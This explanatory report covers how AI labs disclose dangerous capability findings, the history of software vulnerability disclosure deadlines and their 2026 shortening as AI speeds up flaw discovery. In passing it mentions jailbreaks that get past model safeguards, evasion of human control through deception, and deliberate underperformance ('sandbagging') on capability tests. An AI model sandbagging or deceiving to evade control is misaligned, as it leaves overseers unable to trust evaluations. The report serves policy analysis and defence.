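# How AI labs disclose dangerous capabilities, and whether one lab's practice becomes the norm

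## What is a dangerous capability finding, and who can be told about it?

AI labs, the companies that build advanced AI models, test those models for abilities that could cause serious harm. They typically test whether a model can break into computer networks, help an amateur make a biological weapon, or carry out AI research with little supervision. When a lab finds such an ability, it has to choose whom to tell and how much to say. The choice is awkward because facts that help a power company prepare for an attack may also help somebody plan one.

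A dangerous capability finding is evidence that a model can do something that could cause serious harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that demonstrating that a system can complete a task tells us little about when the system would attempt it or how often it would succeed outside the test.

Which abilities count as dangerous is still somewhat vague. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes an early-warning system in the United States for capabilities useful for both protection and harm. It draws on interviews with 66 experts, many of whom independently complained that existing definitions were too loose. Its working definition comes from a 2023 US executive order, which covered strong performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological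 or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

### Flaws, jailbreaks and incidents

A capability finding is about what a model can do, whereas a software flaw is a defect that the software's maker can fix. If a model finds four hundred security flaws in web browsers, the lab has four hundred flaws to report to the browsers' makers and one capability finding, which is that the model can find such flaws. After the makers fix all four hundred, the model can still search for more.

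A dangerous capability finding also differs from a flaw in the model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt or trick that gets past them. The developer may be able to block a jailbreak without removing the ability behind it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* suggests that labs' reporting forms should ask people which of the two they have found, though it concedes that the distinction can be unclear, since someone may have used a jailbreak to reach the dangerous ability.

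In June 2026, the US government used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American lab Anthropic. To comply, Anthropic switched both off for all customers. Anthropic believed the government was responding to a jailbreak that amounted to asking a model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It objected that the flaws were simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after its own researchers had tested the safeguards. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) traces the dispute to the lack of an agreed way to measure how much the jailbreak added to what anyone could already do. A report that describes only the jailbreak doesn't show how serious it is, because that depends largely on the capability it unlocks.

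A capability finding is also different from an incident. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "incident" only for real-world events that have led to harm, loss or a breach of policy, but a capability finding can exist before anything has happened. The paper's nearest term is "hazard", a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Its survey of 12 existing systems for reporting AI problems sorts what each one accepts into vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents, with no separate category for capabilities.

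The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting is one-way: a company notifies an authority after a defined event, generally under a legal duty. Information sharing is continuous and aims to prevent harm, and it includes voluntary briefings to officials about a new capability. A rule that obliges labs to report incidents may therefore not require them to disclose a dangerous capability that has not yet led to an incident.

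### How a lab arrives at a finding

Labs usually begin with specialists, who work out how an attack might unfold and which steps hold most attackers back, and then design tests around those steps. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three main kinds of test. Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks that are quick to run and easy to compare across models. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and probe what the model will give them. Controlled trials, also known as uplift studies, measure how much a model helps people by comparing novices' success at the same task with and without it. Labs also keep versions with weakened safeguards for testing, because they reason that a motivated attacker would get around the safeguards anyway.

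A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers prompted it badly, gave it poor tools, or mistook a refusal for inability. The Forum also lists deliberate underperformance ("sandbagging") as a possible cause. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures part of the problem by varying how many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, models could use on each problem. The researchers, working mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On five of the seven, their budgets were ten to a thousand times the usual ones, and on the two hacking benchmarks a single attempt could use 50 or 100 million tokens. Scores rose substantially in several fields, including cybersecurity, and newer models reached higher scores when given larger budgets.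 A test with a fixed, modest budget may therefore understate each new generation's abilities by more than the last.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about a test set-up if it omits how testers elicited those capabilities, or drew them out. Riegler and colleagues argue that offensive ability belongs to the model, the software around it and the test procedure together, so even a striking positive result may owe much to the tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes better elicitation methods among its priorities, including ways to infer abilities that rarely appear in a laboratory. For now, failing to find a capability is weaker evidence than finding one.

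A lab's response to the result depends first on its safety framework, the published policy that lists the capabilities it tests for and says what it does when a model has them. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of the twelve set capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework at that date had two. A model reached "High" if it significantly increased the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and it then needed adequate safeguards before release. A model reached "Critical" if it created an unprecedented kind of threat, and it then needed safeguards during development.

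### Levels of detail and audiences

Suppose a lab's security team tests a new model on a replica of a water utility's network. In six of ten attempts, the model gets from an office laptop to the pump controls without human help, exploiting two previously unreported flaws in commercial software along the way. The previous model never reached the controls. The lab could describe this finding at four levels of detail.

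The table shows them beside the reporting tiers for biology tests in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). Applying those tiers to a hacking case is an extrapolation, but the same reasoning applies well enough.

| Level of detail | What the lab would disclose | Widest audience, by analogy with the biology tiers |
|---|---|---|
| That the capability exists | The model can take over an industrial network unaided | The public |
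| How strong it is | Six successes in ten attempts, against none for the previous model | The public in general, but perhaps only an overall risk level once the model has crossed a threshold |
| How the lab measured it | The replica's layout, the tools and token budget, whether anyone was defending the network | An outline for the public, the full method for trusted experts |
| The method or output itself | Prompts, transcripts, working attack code, the two unreported flaws | Those who must act on it |

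Such caution is a response to information hazards, which Bostrom (2011) defines as risks that arise from spreading true information. His types of hazard roughly match the table. Attack code is a data hazard, because the specifics can be used to do harm. The mere fact that a model can write such code is an idea hazard, because proof that something is possible may persuade a rival who can work out the details to try. Even old information can be an attention hazard if it points attackers towards the most promising target. Secrecy also carries a risk, since an adversary who notices it may conclude that the hidden information is valuable. *Information Hazards* catalogues these harms but does not weigh them against the benefits of openness, so it cannot settle how much a lab should publish.

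The smallest audience for a finding is the lab's own staff, and disclosure to each larger audience is harder to take back. The testers already know, and the people who decide on release have to know, but most employees don't need the test transcripts. Those employees may still have access to the model, and *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* lists loose internal permissions among the ways a dangerous capability reaches the wrong person.

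A lab could also tell government officials, who could repeat the water-utility test and warn operators. Whether officials are told may depend on loosely worded commitments. Google DeepMind's framework says the company will "aim to share relevant information" with the authorities when a model reaches a threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company half marks on information sharing because of that kind of vagueness. Labs also have reasons to keep quiet, and *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) lists among them the risk of leaked trade secrets, damage to reputation and legal exposure. For example, a tester whose model pieced together classified nuclear information might commit an offence just by handling it.

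Rival labs could check their own models for the same ability, but they are also the audience best equipped to reproduce it. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share three categories of information: flaws in their models, threats such as attempts to steal them, and "capabilities of concern". Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have shared the information the agreement covers, but its examples are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, none of which is a capability finding.

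Chosen defenders are the people who can reduce the harm, in this case water utilities, security firms and the makers of the control software. The software makers need full details of the two flaws soon, and the long-standing practice of reporting flaws privately, often with a deadline for publication, already covers this. The other defenders need time. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* observes that they get it only while attackers either do not know that the capability exists or cannot get a model that has it. A lab can extend that time by saying little about the capability and guarding the model. It can also give defenders a head start through a limited release, which gives chosen users access to the model before the public or instead of the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

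The public is told last, usually through a system card, the report that a developer publishes on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The Forum's biology tiers allow researchers to keep most potentially harmful information private once a model has crossed a threshold, but some of the experts behind the tiers want more openness than usual when a lab claims that a model *lacks* an ability. Both positions are reasonable, since a claim of absence needs checking and reveals little to an attacker. Together, they mean that the public would learn the most about the models testers are least worried about, and that readers could take a sudden drop in detail as a sign that a model had crossed a threshold.

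### Telling and holding back

Many labs publish system cards, but a common practice becomes a norm only when others expect labs to follow it and object when one doesn't. If a lab released a powerful model without a system card and nobody complained, publishing the cards would be a habit, however many labs did it. How people react when a lab drops a practice is therefore better evidence of a norm than how many labs follow it.

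Two norms apply to the disclosure of dangerous capabilities. The norm of telling is the expectation that a developer reveals that a dangerous capability exists. The norm of holding back is the expectation that a developer withholds the details, or the model, that would let others misuse it. In the water-utility case, a lab that says nothing and keeps using the model follows the norm of holding back but breaks the norm of telling. A lab that posts the transcripts tells but fails to hold back. So does a lab that announces the result and releases the model's weights openly, since anyone can download them and nobody can recall them.

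A lab can keep both norms by announcing the result and withholding the method. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, takes roughly this position. It argues that a lab can endanger the public just by having a powerful model, because someone may steal it or employees may misuse it. It also argues that people deserve to know about risks that others impose on them. But it accepts that disclosure need not be immediate and that secrecy provides some security.

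Announcing a result without the details still gives rivals the hint that Bostrom worried about, and it makes the claim hard for outsiders to believe or test. A lab that calls its model too dangerous to release may be giving an honest warning or advertising, and readers can't tell which without knowing how the lab measured the danger.

Labs are also tempted to disclose too little and too much for different reasons. A lab that stays silent avoids awkward questions from regulators and customers, and keeps competitors from learning what is possible. Outsiders may never find out that it withheld something it should have disclosed, unless an employee speaks up or an independent tester finds the same ability. Publishing findings or releasing a model brings revenue, users and scientific credit. Everyone can see when a lab has published or released too much, but by then other people have the code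 or the model, and the lab cannot take it back.

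## How did software security settle on deadlines for disclosing flaws?

People who look for security flaws in software faced a similar choice decades before AI labs did. If a finder tells only the software's maker (the vendor), a fix may take years while attackers look for the same flaw. Telling everyone warns users and attackers at once. The usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it later, usually after a fix or a deadline. The time between the private report and publication is the disclosure window. For about a decade the default window was 90 days, which Google chose in 2014 for one of its research teams.

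### From private reports to deadlines

At first, someone who found a flaw typically told the vendor and waited as long as the vendor took to fix it. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) describes how finders in the 1990s grew impatient with slow vendors and published flaws on open mailing lists such as Bugtraq, sometimes with instructions for exploiting them, which they called full disclosure. The developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system, supported this and argued that a proper security fix typically took about an hour to write and release. Microsoft had to test its patches against far more software, and one flaw in Ozment's data took 758 days to patch.

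Supporters of full disclosure argued that publicity let users protect themselves and pushed vendors to act. Opponents replied that publishing a flaw before its patch caused more attacks. But most opponents accepted that some vendors would do nothing without a threat, so they turned to deadlines.

Two policies from 2000 set vendors different deadlines, one for replying to a report and the other for fixing the flaw. A hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy wrote RFPolicy, which gave a vendor five working days to reply. If the vendor replied and had good reasons for needing more time, the finder was supposed to wait. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which often mediates between finders and vendors, gave vendors 45 days to fix the flaw, with extensions for unusually difficult ones. Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal proposed another policy in 2002 but later retracted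 it.

Vendors favoured the phrase "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who published before the patch was irresponsible. In June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, a Google engineer, published a Windows flaw five days after reporting it to Microsoft. The next month, several Google researchers proposed a 60-day limit for serious flaws. Within days Microsoft announced that it would replace the word "responsible" with "coordinated". The new name was less insulting to people who found flaws, but Microsoft still expected them to wait for the patch unless attackers were already using the flaw. The international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014, covers how vendors should receive reports and issue advisories but sets no universal deadline.

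By then, Google's researchers had followed coordinated disclosure for more than a decade. In Project Zero (2019), the Google team that wrote the 90-day rule recalls that before the rule, many fixes took over six months and some never came.

### How one team's rule became the default

Google launched Project Zero in July 2014 to search for unknown flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. Project Zero told the vendor in each report that it would publish the flaw after 90 days, whether or not a patch existed. This rule let the finder decide how long to wait before disclosure, a decision that Microsoft's version of coordination left to the vendor. Project Zero didn't need anybody's agreement to impose the deadline because it already had the information.

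The team had leverage largely because it consistently carried out its threat to publish. Of the 2,131 flaws in its count by July 2025, it had published 95 when users had no patch. It also reported flaws to the same companies repeatedly. Schoen (2022) counts 376 reports under the deadline between 2019 and 2021, including 96 to Microsoft and 85 to Apple. A vendor that expects dozens of reports has a reason to speed up its whole patching process, which a single report would hardly justify. Google's size probably helped too, because a lone researcher has more to fear from a vendor's lawyers.

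The first serious test of the rule came that winter. In late December 2014 Project Zero published an unpatched flaw in Windows 8.1. On 11 January 2015 it published another, two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, though Microsoft had asked Google to wait. Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's security response, complained publicly that the decision felt like a "gotcha" and could hurt customers.

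In February 2015 Google kept the deadline but began allowing vendors up to 14 extra days if they committed to shipping a patch within that time. In announcing the change, Google (2015) reported that vendors had fixed 85% of 154 flaws within 90 days, rising to 95% for the 73 filed and fixed since 1 October 2014. The improvement is less impressive than it looks because only about four and a half months had passed since 1 October, so any flaw that took longer than that to fix could not be among the 73.

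Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (about 85%) within 90 days and another 238 within the 14-day grace period, bringing the total to 96.9%. The other 60 became public without a patch. Project Zero also reports that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These signs are encouraging, but the team had no comparable figures from before the deadline. It also understands that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that others found.

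Project Zero then changed the rule to address problems the deadline alone had not solved. Until 2020 it usually published a report as soon as the vendor released a fix. Willis (2020) announced that the team would wait the full 90 days by default, partly to get more users to install patches. Attackers can work out a flaw by studying its patch, so users remain exposed during the patch gap, the time between a fix's release and its installation. In 2021 the team moved to "90+30", which gave vendors 90 days to release a fix and users another 30 to install it before the team published the details. For flaws that attackers were already exploiting, Project Zero's *90+30 policy* allowed vendors seven days, with a possible three-day extension.

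Fixes were also delayed further up the supply chain, where a chip maker might fix its driver software long before phone makers passed the fix on to their customers. Willis (2025) therefore announced a trial in which Project Zero would reveal within about a week that it had reported a flaw, while keeping the technical details private. The team had once declined to announce this, although it thought attackers would learn almost nothing from knowing only that a complex product had a flaw.

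#### Who followed, and who didn't

Other finders could copy the rule by putting the same deadline in their reports. Facebook did so in 2020 for flaws its staff found in other organisations' software, and GitHub's security researchers also used 90 days. But some established bodies kept their own deadlines. According to Sophos' *Google's Project Zero highlights patch quality with policy tweak*, CERT allowed 45 days in 2020 and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, allowed 120. Microsoft continued to reject fixed deadlines as a general principle.

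*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension, as the industry norm. The vendors' behaviour suggests the same. Once they were negotiating over 14 days at the end of the window, they had largely accepted having a deadline, even if they disliked who had set it. The rule lasted until November 2026, when *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced a timetable for shortening the window.

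Project Zero made few exceptions, listing ten extensions among 2,103 cases. The longest was for Spectre and Meltdown, which remained private for 216 days. Processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early, and both flaws exploited this in ways that could let one program read another's secrets. Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the problem to chip makers in June 2017. Operating-system developers and cloud companies then had to build defences together, because one firm's early patch could have exposed the rest.

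Meltdown was hard to keep secret even for that long. Researchers at Graz University of Technology and the firm Cyberus found it independently, and press speculation then forced publication on 3 January 2018, six days before the planned date. The case supports both sides of the argument over deadlines, because the repairs needed more than 90 days but the secret was getting out anyway.

#### The harm from missed deadlines

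Project Zero argues that publishing an unpatched flaw gives attackers little, because its reports usually cover only one of the flaws that a working attack needs. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably find a substitute for the published flaw. The patch also tends to arrive soon after a missed deadline, and attackers who use a published flaw run a greater risk of detection.

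This is plausible for a team that has published a few dozen such flaws in ten years. It would be much less plausible if every finder did the same, or if the reports included complete attacks.

### Why the best deadline is neither zero nor infinite

The economic case for deadlines predates Project Zero. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) model a social planner, such as CERT/CC, and a vendor. The planner first announces a protected period, *T*, after which it will publish the flaw. The vendor then chooses when to release a patch, *τ*.

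Patching costs the vendor *C(τ)*, which falls as *τ* grows, because a rushed patch takes programmers away from other work. Users suffer losses *L(τ, T)*, which grow the longer they wait for the patch. The losses build slowly while the flaw is secret, since attackers must first find it for themselves, and much faster after publication. The vendor feels only a fraction *λ* of these losses, for example through lost sales. In simplified notation, then:

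- The vendor minimises *C(τ) + λL(τ, T)*.
- Society as a whole would minimise *C(τ) + L(τ, T)*.

Because *λ* is less than one, a vendor left alone patches too late. The planner can't order the vendor to patch sooner, but can give it a reason to by threatening to publish the flaw.

As an invented example, suppose that a patch released on day *τ* costs $8.1 million divided by *τ*, which is $90,000 on day 90 and $180,000 on day 45. Users lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $16,000 a day once it is public but unpatched. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses.

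| Planner's choice | Vendor patches on | Cost of patching | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never publish before the patch | Day 180 | $45,000 | $180,000 | $225,000 |
| Publish after 90 days | Day 90 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $180,000 |
| Publish immediately | Day 45 | $180,000 | $720,000 | $900,000 |

Without a deadline, the vendor delays the patch for as long as each extra day saves it more than the $250 that day costs. With the 90-day deadline, each day late would save the vendor about $1,000 in patching costs but cost it $4,000, so it patches on time. Immediate publication produces the fastest patch, but it leaves users exposed for 45 days to every attacker who reads the announcement.

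The same arithmetic shows that a deadline can backfire. If the vendor bore only a hundredth of its users' losses, it would ignore the 90-day limit and patch on day 225. Total costs would reach about $2.3 million, compared with $909,000 with no deadline. The planner would do better to allow 225 days, the shortest deadline this vendor would respect. So a vendor that cares little about its users may need a longer deadline, even if that seems unfair, unless someone can make it care more.

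Arora and colleagues go further than this example by letting the vendor choose the patch's quality, and they find that more time doesn't always produce a better patch. They also consider users who can protect themselves with a workaround, such as switching off the faulty feature. Workarounds give the planner more leverage, which favours a shorter period.

Hasan Cavusoglu, Huseyin Cavusoglu and Srinivasan Raghunathan, whose 2005 model Ozment summarises, concluded that the best deadline depends on how hard the patch is to write, how much risk the flaw carries and who uses the software. They also found that when a flaw affects several vendors, no policy can guarantee that all of them will release a patch. Because the best deadline varies, a uniform 90 days is unlikely to be ideal for any particular flaw. Its advantage is that everybody knows it in advance and no vendor can spend the 90 days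 arguing for more.

There is also evidence that real vendors respond to disclosure. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang (2010) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor with an unpatched flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones, and severe flaws were patched sooner. An earlier study by Arora and others had also found faster patching after immediate disclosure, along with more attacks. Disclosure therefore appears to make vendors patch faster, but that alone doesn't show that users were better off.

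### Does finding flaws make software safer?

The argument for deadlines assumes that people should look for flaws. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned that assumption. If a researcher finds a flaw and tells nobody, it causes no break-ins until an attacker finds it too. If the researcher reports it and the vendor releases a patch, attackers learn where to look, while many users install the patch late or never. Reporting flaws therefore helps only if it noticeably reduces the number left to find, or if it removes flaws that attackers would soon have found.

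Rescorla doubted both. In four operating systems, he found no clear decline in the rate at which people discovered new flaws. He separately studied the ages of 1,391 flaws found between 1997 and 2002, and the most optimistic fit to the whole set implied that half would still be undiscovered after about two and a half years. With so many flaws available, two people searching more or less at random would seldom find the same one. He also thought that an attacker with a secret flaw couldn't use it many times before somebody noticed.

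Some of the first replies came from readers of a cryptography mailing list. Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, different people tended to find the same bugs. Rescorla agreed that nobody had studied such independent discovery enough to settle the matter. Birger Toedtmann argued that Rescorla had overlooked automated attacks, which can do enormous damage before defenders react.

Ozment then tested the argument on better data. He traced 39 flaws in OpenBSD 2.2 through the system's source code, recording when programmers introduced and repaired each one. Two of the ten statistical models he applied to the monthly counts fitted acceptably. One implied that only about four flaws remained, and the other about eleven. But the sample was small, and Rescorla pointed out that models without any depletion might fit as well. In later work with Stuart Schechter, Ozment found that depletion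 started later and went more slowly than he first estimated, though reports of flaws in the old code still declined over time. These findings weaken this half of Rescorla's argument but don't refute it.

Ozment's evidence on repeat discoveries is a stronger objection. He went through Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 and contacted the people they credited. At least two people had independently reported 14 (7.69%) of the 182 flaws with a credited finder. Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because finders use similar tools, and when someone discovers a new type of flaw, others look for examples of it in the same popular products. In three months of 2004, finders published 22 flaws in graphics libraries alone.

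A rate of about 8% is too high to ignore, as Rescorla did in his model, but nobody else reported most of the flaws while Microsoft was working on them. His calculation also leaves out some benefits of publishing flaws. Project Zero argues that published flaws help engineers eliminate whole classes of error and build software that limits the damage from the next flaw.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

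How long a vendor should have to fix a flaw before it is disclosed depends partly on how often other people find the same flaw independently, which is called rediscovery. If rediscovery is rare, a slow fix will seldom harm users, but if it is common, each extra week of secrecy leaves them open to attackers who already know about the flaw. The rate of rediscovery also matters to governments when an intelligence agency finds a flaw and has to choose between using it and having it fixed. Two studies from 2017 gave very different estimates of that rate.

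*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND Corporation study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examines more than 200 software flaws and the attack code written for them. A private group had kept the flaws secret so that it could use them. The study defines the collision rate as the share of flaws that others independently discover and disclose in a given period. CyberScoop reports that, in data from 2002 to 2016, this rate was 0.87% after 90 days, about 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. The flaws stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average.

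*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws reported to the makers of the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. Except for OpenSSL, the data included only flaws of high or critical severity. A flaw counted as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. Only two of the 57 OpenSSL flaws were rediscovered.

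Those figures are revised. The first version of the paper relied on labels in Chrome's bug database that marked reports as duplicates, but some of those were repeat reports from one person or from Google's own automated testing system. Herr and colleagues checked the records by hand and removed these repeats, which lowered the rates for both browsers. They still counted a flaw if Google's system and an outsider had each found it, which is reasonable because attackers can run similar tools.

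The gap between the studies is wider than the difference between 5.7% and 12.7%, because the figures cover different periods. RAND's 5.7% covers a full year. Herr and colleagues could observe a second report only between the first report and the flaw's publication, and for Chrome and Android more than 60% of rediscoveries came in the first month. It is probably fairer to compare their 12.7% with RAND's 90-day figure of less than 1%.

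The two studies also followed different kinds of flaw. A group that plans to use its flaws for years has good reason to prefer obscure ones. RAND suggested, in a passage that Flashpoint quotes, that private attackers may look for different flaws from those that public bug hunters report. Many people look for flaws in browsers and phones, often using the same automated tools and hoping for a reward, so more than one person finds the easier flaws.

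Each method also misses some repeat discoveries. RAND's researchers could not know if a second attacker had found one of the flaws in their data and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues stop counting when a flaw becomes public, and finders who learn that someone else found it first have little reason to file a report. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes the related point that the RAND data record how often secret flaws became public, which is slightly different from what critics of government secrecy worry about. Neither study directly measures how often an attacker has the flaw that a defender has just reported.

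Two cases show some of that overlap. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked attack tools from the US National Security Agency, and Herr and colleagues note that other attackers already had one of five serious flaws in the leak. They warn against treating this as a rate of 20%, since nobody outside the agency knows how many flaws it held. Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about three years before two separate teams found it within days of each other. An average rate can't predict a coincidence like that, and even one is serious when the library is used across the internet.

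Taken at face value, RAND's estimate means that someone else would find fewer than one in a hundred flaws during a 90-day window. On Herr and colleagues' figures, it could be one in ten, or one in five for Android. Their higher figures make the case for a deadline much stronger, although 90 days is tolerable on either estimate if the vendor uses the time to write a patch. According to Landolt and colleagues, such a window depends on attackers not already having the flaw, the vendor finishing its patch before they rediscover it, and users installing the patch before anyone can use it to develop an attack.

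All these estimates predate AI models that could search for flaws on their own. The RAND data end in 2016 and Herr and colleagues' data end in 2017, when people found flaws by reading code and running conventional automated tools.

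## Why are those deadlines being cut now that AI finds the flaws?

In November 2026 Project Zero and Anthropic each announced shorter disclosure windows and gave AI as the reason. A 90-day window is reasonable if other people rarely find the same flaw, fixes take weeks to write, and attackers need time to turn a patch into an attack. AI has clearly made other people more likely to find the same flaw and helped attackers turn patches into attacks faster. The evidence that it has sped up fixes is more mixed, so shorter deadlines are somewhat risky.

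### What AI has changed

Many people can now run a capable model over the same program, and two people using similar models may well find the same flaw. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the share of flaws language models found on CyberGym, an academic test, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

It's less clear how much rediscovery has risen. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports a higher rate but gives no figure. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, searched Anthropic's public records for signs of rediscovery and counted 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Some of those patches may have been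 routine changes that happened to remove the flaw. A flaw in OpenSSL is a clearer case, because Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reports that a firm called AISLE found it and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

Attackers also need less time to turn a patch into an attack. In the RAND data, Ablon reports that it used to take a median of 22 days to get from finding a usable flaw to having a working exploit. Silvanovich now considers zero days a reasonable, though imperfect, estimate of how long attackers need once a patch is out. On that view, the 30 days that Project Zero used to allow for installing a patch no longer serve their purpose and may give users a false sense of secrecy.

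Anthropic's case for faster fixes is that models can help write them. Some large vendors seem to have sped up, and Anthropic reports that Oracle is finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. But in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to patch six serious flaws. The models seldom closed every known attack route without wrongly changing how the software behaved. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the success rate may be higher now.

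*After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) points out that once vendors have written a patch, they still have to check that it breaks nothing else, adapt it to older versions and schedule a release, and customers then have to install it. The paper cites Verizon's finding that in 2025 organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws that attackers were already using, down from 38% the year before, while the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. These figures describe customers installing patches rather than vendors writing them, and they predate the strongest models. Still, they give little reason to think that repairs have kept pace with discovery.

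### How much does a shorter window help?

An illustrative calculation shows what is at stake. RAND estimated that outsiders find 5.7% of flaws within a year. Suppose that the chance is the same every day, and that AI makes rediscovery *k* times as fast. The probability that someone else finds a given flaw within *t* days is then:

*p(t)* = 1 − 0.943^(*kt*/365)

The table compares RAND's rate (*k* = 1) with one twenty times as high. The factor of twenty is invented, since nobody has published a measurement.

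| Disclosure window | Chance of rediscovery at RAND's rate | Chance at twenty times that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.4% | 25% |
| 60 days | 1.0% | 18% |
| 45 days | 0.7% | 13% |
| 30 days | 0.5% | 9% |

At the old rate of rediscovery, cutting the window from 90 days to 30 would prevent about one flaw in a hundred from being rediscovered while still secret. At the higher rate, it would prevent about 16 in a hundred, which makes the case for a shorter window much stronger.

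Assuming a constant rate makes the shorter window look better than it should. RAND's own 90-day figure was 0.87%, lower than the 1.4% in the table. Herr and colleagues found that most rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within the first month. If 60% of the 25% risk fell in the first 30 days, a 30-day window would still leave a 15% chance of rediscovery.

The benefit also depends on vendors meeting the new deadline. If vendors use all the time they have and patch 860 of 1,000 flaws by day 30, the shorter window prevents the rediscovery of about 137 of those 860, assuming the higher rate. But the other 140 become public without a patch, which cancels the gain. The true break-even point is probably lower than 140, because publication informs every attacker, while a single rediscovery informs one party, who may well be another defender. Vendors missed about 15% of Project Zero's deadlines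 even with 90 days, so the case for 30 days depends on them becoming much faster.

### Three policies

Project Zero announced its new rule, "Full X", on 13 November. The team will publish each flaw *X* days after reporting it, with *X* falling in steps from 90 to 30. Anthropic announced on 16 November that it would move to shorter windows on 1 January 2027. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives the full terms. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no standard window.

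| Clause | Project Zero | Anthropic, from January 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from report to publication | 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | No fixed time |
| Extensions | None, apart from rare exceptions | 14 days on request if the maintainer is making progress; more for unusually difficult fixes | Open-ended by default |
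| Severity | Makes no difference | Decides between 30 and 45 days; Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating | A disagreement may lead OpenAI to publish |
| Release of a patch | Makes no difference to the date | Full technical details generally follow 30 days later | Publication usually still needs the vendor's consent |
| Attackers already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | OpenAI may publish |
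| No reply from the maintainer | Publication on the usual date | Outside coordinator after 15 days, publication on the usual date | OpenAI may publish |

Suppose a finder reports a serious flaw on 1 March 2027 and the vendor never fixes it. Anthropic would publish on 31 March, or on 14 April if it granted the extension, and Project Zero would publish on 30 April. If the vendor instead released a patch on 20 March, Anthropic would normally wait until 19 April to publish the full technical details, while Project Zero's date would stay the same. OpenAI would have no set publication date in either case.

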